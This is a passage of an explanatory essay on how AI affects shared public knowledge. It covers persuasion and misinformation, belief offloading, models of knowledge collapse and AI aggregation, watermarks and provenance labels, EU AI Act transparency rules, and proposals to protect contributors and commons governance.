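This fits a 2023 argument by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study media and misinformation, that demand and distribution limit misinformation more than supply does. The internet already held far more falsehood than anyone could read, so producing more of it more cheaply should change little unless people want it and platforms deliver it to them. Jones and Bergen mention two further reasons for doubt: AI might not improve on the best messages people can write, and opposing sides' efforts might cancel out.

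The 2026 experiments have resolved the doubt about quality, at least for text conversations. The argument about distribution still holds for strangers who want to push messages at the public. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that how many people see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is.

The sceptics' argument that distribution is scarce is much weaker for the chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people choose to talk to them every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that changed how its chatbot discusses immigration would already have an audience. Rival campaigns wouldn't necessarily cancel this out, because the company also decides which positions its model will argue for. Nobody has shown that a major company has swung an election this way.

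In *The actual epistemic crisis*, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2026) agrees that AI is an epistemic disaster but thinks it exploits an older one. Nobody can personally judge the safety of every drug, building and brake system, he writes, so people rely on expert agencies and can judge only whether those agencies seem honest, for example by checking whether their officials used to work for the companies they regulate. In his account, large companies captured the agencies long before AI arrived, so people had already lost their means of settling such questions. One of his everyday examples is a fraudster who phones pretending to be a bank and demands personal details, which is believable because real banks do the same.

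Doctorow is probably right that fakes do more harm where trust is already low, but AI fakes can still do serious harm there. His essay offers examples rather than measurements, so it can't show how much of the present distrust comes from captured agencies and how much from other causes. Researchers could test his account by checking whether AI fakes do the most damage in countries and fields whose institutions already had the worst records.

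### Letting the model do the thinking

Chatbots may also affect reasoning when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes people who hold a belief mainly because an AI system endorsed it. The paper distinguishes "assisted" offloading, in which the system offers reasons and comparisons that the user works through, from "automated" offloading, in which the user takes little part. The difference matters for groups because, in the voting example, people who worked through the chatbot's reasons would catch some of its mistakes, and they wouldn't all catch the same ones.

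It is less clear whether offloading weakens people's ability to think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Gerlich's finding that frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking, and that offloading statistically accounted for some of the link. But people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. The paper calls for controlled, long-term studies of whether human-like chatbots cause people to hand over more of their thinking.

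People can protect themselves from an AI's wrong answers if they notice them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could learn for themselves or copy from an AI that tracked the population's average belief. Easy copying did not leave the population better off, a result that anthropologists call Rogers' paradox. The paradox disappeared when people went back to learning for themselves after a copied answer had failed. It is easy to notice that a recipe or a piece of code doesn't work, but someone who believes a false political claim may never find out that it is false.

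### Peterson's model of narrowing

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models how a society could lose unusual ideas even though they remain available. It represents knowledge as a bell curve, with common ideas in the centre and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose to learn traditionally, learn through AI or not learn at all. Learning through AI takes fewer resources, but it draws ideas only from the centre, while traditional learning draws them from anywhere on the curve.

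Public knowledge is a second curve, built from the 100 most recent ideas that people have learned. Peterson measures how far it is from the truth with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx )

People earn more if the idea they learn moves public knowledge closer to the truth. Rare ideas therefore become more valuable as others neglect them, which gives people a reason to seek them out again. But people can judge the value of each method of learning only from its past results, and they adjust slowly.

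With no discount on AI, the distance ends at 0.09. If AI is 20% cheaper than traditional learning, it ends at 0.22, which Peterson gives as 2.3 times further from the truth. At a 50% discount it is 0.40. (He calls this 3.2 times further, but his own distances imply more than four.)

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the default settings, AI never returns anything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which excludes over 40% of all knowledge. When Peterson moved the cut-off to two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. He also assumes that a new generation arrives every ten rounds and mistakes the range of ideas it inherits for all knowledge. Without this turnover, the tails still get thinner, but the loss doesn't grow over time. If people learn faster which method is more worthwhile, they offset much of the damage. The 2.3 figure therefore illustrates a mechanism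 and is not an estimate of what AI is doing.

Real models favour typical answers in some ways. Peterson repeatedly asked two small models, Phi-2 and Llama 2, for lists of twenty languages. They named Italian 508 times and a sign language only once, although sign languages have about 72 million users and Italian about 68 million speakers. Both models are now old, and the test measures only what a model offers by default. A user who asked for sign languages would presumably get some, so the harm falls on people who don't know there is anything else to ask for.

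The narrowing can also reinforce itself. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates chatbots that search for documents before answering, and finds that their answers become more alike when they retrieve their own earlier answers. Human writers can also contribute to this loop. Someone might get a list of the best films of all time from ChatGPT, then write an article about it entirely in their own words. An AI detector would classify the article as human-written, but a chatbot that later retrieved it would still be drawing on a chatbot's opinion. The share of AI text on the web may therefore understate how much of the web's content comes from models. Writers who all relied on Google's top results caused a similar problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

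### One model or many?

Two of the economists behind the knowledge-collapse model have also studied what happens when a whole society consults one AI. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, start with people who each have one piece of evidence about some fact. In every round, people replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to and the AI's latest answer:

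pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) · Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ · a(t)

Here *p* is a person's belief, *T* is how much attention each person pays to each other person, *a* is the AI's answer and β is how much a person relies on it. The AI in turn learns from the population:

a(t+1) = ρ · a(t) + (1 − ρ) · Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(t)

The weights α describe whose beliefs count most in the AI's training data, and a low ρ means the AI updates quickly. Everyone eventually agrees, and the "learning gap" is the distance between their shared belief and the simple average of all the original evidence.

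Even without AI, a divided society gives its majority too much influence. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, so it holds 67% of the evidence, and links within groups are five times as likely as links between them. Members of the majority then give the minority 9% of their attention, while members of the minority give the majority 29%. The consensus puts 76% of the weight on the majority's evidence.

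An AI could correct this by giving the minority more weight, but its designers would need to know how divided the society is and how much each group relies on the AI. If the AI updates quickly, practically no choice of training weights improves learning across the whole range of plausible societies, because the AI keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced. Some choices do improve learning across that range if the AI updates slowly enough. Training data that lean heavily towards the majority (more than 80% of the weight in the example) always make learning worse.

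The comparison between one AI and several adds a second topic, and each group has evidence about only one topic. For example, one region may know about its hospitals and another about its farms. Local aggregators, which could be newspapers or specialised AI models, each learn from the group that knows their topic, which improves learning on both. If a single global AI replaces them, learning gets worse on at least one topic, because the AI applies the same training weights to both. Weights that favour the group that knows about hospitals improve learning about hospitals but worsen it about farms.

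The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. The local aggregators learn only from people who know the subject, and those same people rely on them most. Real local newspapers are not always so well informed. The global AI can't give more weight to doctors on medicine and to farmers on soil, though a real language model can, at least to some extent. The theorem is more about using one set of weights for every subject than about how many AI systems there are. Ten companies that trained on the same web pages in the same way would have much the same problem as one.

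## What would protect the epistemic commons?

Proposals for protecting the epistemic commons act on the content people see, the models that produce it, the people who contribute knowledge, or the tools for checking it. Nobody has tested any of them on a whole society. Small experiments have found mixed results for AI fact-checking and disappointing results for AI labels. Some measures that protect contributors would also restrict access to the knowledge those people contribute.

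### Labels, watermarks and provenance records

Provenance records, watermarks and labels could help readers and search companies sort through large amounts of content. Under C2PA, the main industry standard for provenance records, a camera or editing program attaches a history to the image file and signs it with a cryptographic key. The signature covers a digital fingerprint of the image, so if someone alters the image without adding to the history, the image no longer matches the fingerprint. But anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and a photo without one might be fake or might just come from an older camera.

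A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. In a common method for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favours words from one half. A person writing without the key would pick from the favoured half about 50% of the time. Suppose a 200-word text contains 140 favoured words instead of the expected 100. Fewer than one in 100 million human texts would score that high by chance, so whoever holds the key can be confident that the model wrote it. If someone rewords the text and the count drops to 120, about one human text in 350 would score as high. A platform that checks millions of posts would get far too many false alarms if it flagged every text with that score. Short texts are also hard to classify because they have too few words to rule out chance. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers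 can turn the watermark off.

Even perfect labels would show only how a text or picture was made, not whether it is true. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a real photograph misleads when taken out of context, while much AI editing, such as removing a background, is harmless.

Labels may not make people more sceptical either. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the text and others that a human expert had. Nearly all of them believed the label, but it made no significant difference to how much the arguments persuaded them or how accurate they thought the arguments were. A label on a fake video of a politician would presumably matter more, because viewers mainly want to know whether the event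 happened.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more informative record with four levels of human supervision. This would distinguish an article that an expert had checked from one that nobody had read. A signature can prove who approved an article, but not how carefully they read it. Detailed records also threaten privacy, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge, since governments could use them to trace authors.

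### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission lists two main duties for providers, the companies that supply AI systems. They must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, and they must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. Deployers, who use the systems, must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose when text on matters of public interest is AI-generated and no human has reviewed it.

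The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, delayed only part of this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. That period is over, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems. It does not cover some kinds of output, such as source code, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*.

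The exception for reviewed text is important for news because it lets a newspaper publish AI-written articles without telling readers, if an editor has properly checked them. *EU AI Act update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that a cursory check is not enough, and that the exception lapses if AI materially changes the text after an editor has approved it. The exception is sensible because readers need someone to be responsible for an article more than they need to know which software wrote it. But it will work only if regulators can tell a real review from a cursory one.

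CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* reports that companies can show they comply with the requirements by following a voluntary code of practice. Around 190 organisations had signed it by 31 July, according to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can impose common rules instead. It is too early to know whether these measures help readers, and people who run covert influence campaigns are unlikely to label their work.

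### Changing the models

Labels are no help to someone who knows that an answer came from a chatbot and wants to know whether to believe it. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, propose three standards for AI agents that find, judge and produce knowledge:

- Competence includes telling established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping up with events. An agent that learns there is a new pope should also revise related claims about the Catholic Church's views.
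- Falsifiability means that other people can check a claim and show it to be wrong. An agent should list its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting sources, and state what would overturn its conclusion.
- Epistemic virtue means avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and revising one's views when the evidence changes.

The second standard is the hardest to meet. A model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and researchers can't yet reliably tell when this happens. Readers may also skip long explanations, or trust an answer more just because it comes with an explanation. Marchal and colleagues expect some users to find an agent pedantic if it keeps raising other views. A company that competes for those users has a reason to leave those views out.

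The proposal is a set of principles and includes no experiment to test them. The best evidence that developers can do something comes from Costello and colleagues, who found that instructing a model to be accurate removed most of its power to promote conspiracy theories. This remedy conflicts with the cap on AI accuracy that Acemoglu and colleagues proposed so that people would keep learning for themselves.

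Marchal and colleagues also suggest "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them together as references for checking other material. A sanctuary could break the loop in which chatbots retrieve other chatbots' answers. But its curators would have to decide what to include, and a community can store a book and still ignore its ideas, as Joshi's village library shows.

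### Who is responsible for persuasion?

Companies and regulators disagree about how to handle persuasive AI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for before release. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion. OpenAI removed it in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Such investigations led it to ban Russian and Iranian accounts in 2026. However, investigators can act only after misuse has begun, whereas a test before release can catch the problem earlier.

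The EU moved the other way. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 and separate from the code on labelling, lists "harmful manipulation" among four risks that signatories, including OpenAI, must assess in their most advanced models. The code describes the risk as strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. That description covers a propaganda campaign, but probably not a chatbot that steers millions of people towards the same few ideas without anyone intending it.

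Anthropic covers more of these harms in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The company wants Claude to help people reason well by their own standards and to avoid fostering unhealthy dependence, and it mentions the health of the wider epistemic ecosystem. The constitution also gives a test for manipulation: if Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. These are statements of intent, and outsiders would need to measure Claude's effects on users over months or years to find out whether it meets them.

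### A new bargain for contributors

Even honest models would depend on people who write reference works, answer questions and report the news. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) argues that AI has broken the arrangement that used to reward such people. Macpherson works for the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, and Tumadóttir for Creative Commons, which publishes the standard licences for sharing work freely. Under that arrangement, they say, publishers let search engines copy their pages in return for visitors and acknowledgement. AI companies send back far fewer visitors. In mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler copied 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare that Bandara and colleagues cite.

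According to Macpherson and Tumadóttir, AI companies enclose the commons when they sign exclusive data deals or keep users inside their own products, and publishers enclose it when they defend themselves with lawsuits, blocks and paywalls. Access fees can shut out researchers as crawler blocks do, and Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) gives X's data fees as an example. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, warns that creators who respond to AI with paywalls and stricter licences could destroy the commons they set out to build.

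The two organisations want to keep AI training legal as "fair use", the American rule that allows some copying without permission, and to protect scraping in the public interest. They also want to change the economics of the web so that publishers have less reason to close their sites. Werdmuller (2026), in *To protect the web, we need to renegotiate its value*, is sympathetic but points out that nobody has explained how this would work in practice. Until someone does, he expects publishers to keep blocking crawlers, which is rational for each of them.

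Downes (2026) rejects the premise in a commentary with the same title, *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*. He argues that there never was a bargain, because most people online are just talking to each other, and that a new one would favour institutions and bury everyone else in legal language. He is right about casual conversation, but Wikipedia's editors know they are building something for strangers, and they can lose heart if those strangers stop visiting.

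Payment is difficult even where everyone agrees that contributors deserve something. Noroozian and colleagues note that a commons often has no single owner to receive the money. *Mining the commons* adds that charging AI companies for heavy use of Wikipedia seems sensible but also comes close to enclosure. A reasonable compromise is to charge for fast bulk delivery and leave the pages free to read, which covers server costs without charging for the knowledge. However, this doesn't bring back lost editors, and a charity that came to rely on AI companies' money might find it hard to oppose them.

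Bandara and colleagues propose that sites limit how quickly AI agents can request pages, rather than block them all. An agent working for a person would get the same access as that person. This would keep sites open, but an agent won't become an editor after finding a mistake in an article, as a human reader might.

The computer scientist Nick Vincent accepts that data one group gives away can weaken another group's bargaining position, and that companies with the most computing power may benefit most from openness. He would still let communities choose to publish openly under their own rules, so that new data laws don't turn all knowledge into a market.

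### Using AI for repair

AI can also help with the checking that flooding makes harder. On X, users can propose a "community note" for a misleading post, but the note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Soham De, Michiel Bakker and colleagues reported in *Supernotes*, a 2024 paper, that 91% of posts with a proposed note never displayed one.

"Supernotes: Driving Consensus in Crowd-Sourced Fact-Checking" describes a system in which a language model writes many combined versions of the notes users have already proposed for a post. A second model, trained on millions of past ratings, then picks the version most likely to appeal to people with different views. In an experiment with 100 posts, participants preferred this version to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. The experiment did not test whether readers' beliefs became more accurate. The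 system also depends on volunteers to write the original notes, so it would have fewer notes to combine if it made them feel unnecessary and they stopped contributing.

Fully automatic fact-checking has done worse. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues found in 2024 that a language model correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but showing people its verdicts did not make them better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When the model labelled a true headline false, people believed the headline less.

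AI may be more useful for questions that events will settle. In the forecasting site Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, a team of the ten best AI forecasters statistically tied with a team of ten professionals. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025. Forecasts also don't need an appointed judge of the truth, because everyone can see what happened.

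### Can a society manage its knowledge as a commons?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight design principles they shared. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 let each farmer send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter, a limit any neighbour could check by counting the cows.

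Four of her principles show how far the comparison with knowledge goes:

| Principle | Wikipedia | Public discussion as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Written policies on what belongs in an article | No agreed line between members and outsiders, or between speech and pollution |
| Monitoring | Volunteers watch new edits, and each page has a public history | Platforms, governments and researchers each see only part of it |
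| Graduated sanctions | Warnings, then temporary blocks, then bans | Damage to reputation, or removal by a platform or a court |
| Users help make the rules | Editors debate and change policies in public | Companies write most rules for platforms and models |

Wikipedia does well on all four among its editors, but its rules do little to constrain the AI companies that copy it. Noroozian and colleagues apply Ostrom's principles to this problem and call for clear rules on acceptable data use, sanctions for breaking them, and technical standards that distinguish AI crawlers from those of search engines and archives. At present, sites can post instructions to crawlers but can rarely enforce them. Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a report that 30% of scrapes ignored such instructions. Creative Commons' *Sharing in the Age of AI* goes further and argues that the people who create and maintain the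 data should set the rules.

A whole society's discussion fails most of these tests, and passing some of them would be worrying. For example, a single monitor with the power to punish bad contributions would be a censor. Another of Ostrom's principles is more promising. She found that large commons often worked as layers of smaller ones, each with its own rules. Wikipedia, a scientific journal and a local newspaper can each decide whom to admit and how to correct mistakes, without anyone having to govern the whole discussion.

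### Who decides what counts as good?

Marchal and colleagues suggest that protecting shared knowledge might require some centralised moderation, but they call this "fraught territory" because cultures differ in their standards of evidence and authority. On Joshi's view, such moderation could damage the commons by discouraging people from sharing unwelcome evidence.

Defenders of the milder remedies reply that these remedies don't require anyone to decide what is true. A provenance record shows where a picture came from, whatever its message. A funder can use a grant to pay for reporters at a local newspaper without telling them what to conclude.

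This reply is mostly right, but the milder remedies still involve judgements about quality. Someone has to decide which newspapers deserve grants, which books belong in a knowledge sanctuary and whether an editor's review was thorough enough. Wikipedia's policy is to require a reliable source for each claim, so that editors don't have to settle whether the claim is true, but they still have to decide which sources are reliable. In 2017 they decided that the *Daily Mail*, one of Britain's best-selling newspapers, was generally unreliable.

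Such decisions are easier to accept if people can see the reasons for them, object and get the decisions changed. Marchal and colleagues similarly recommend that AI systems that handle knowledge be transparent, open to revision and not controlled by one owner. A newspaper that disagrees with Wikipedia's editors can read their discussion, but a publisher usually can't find out why a chatbot never cites it.
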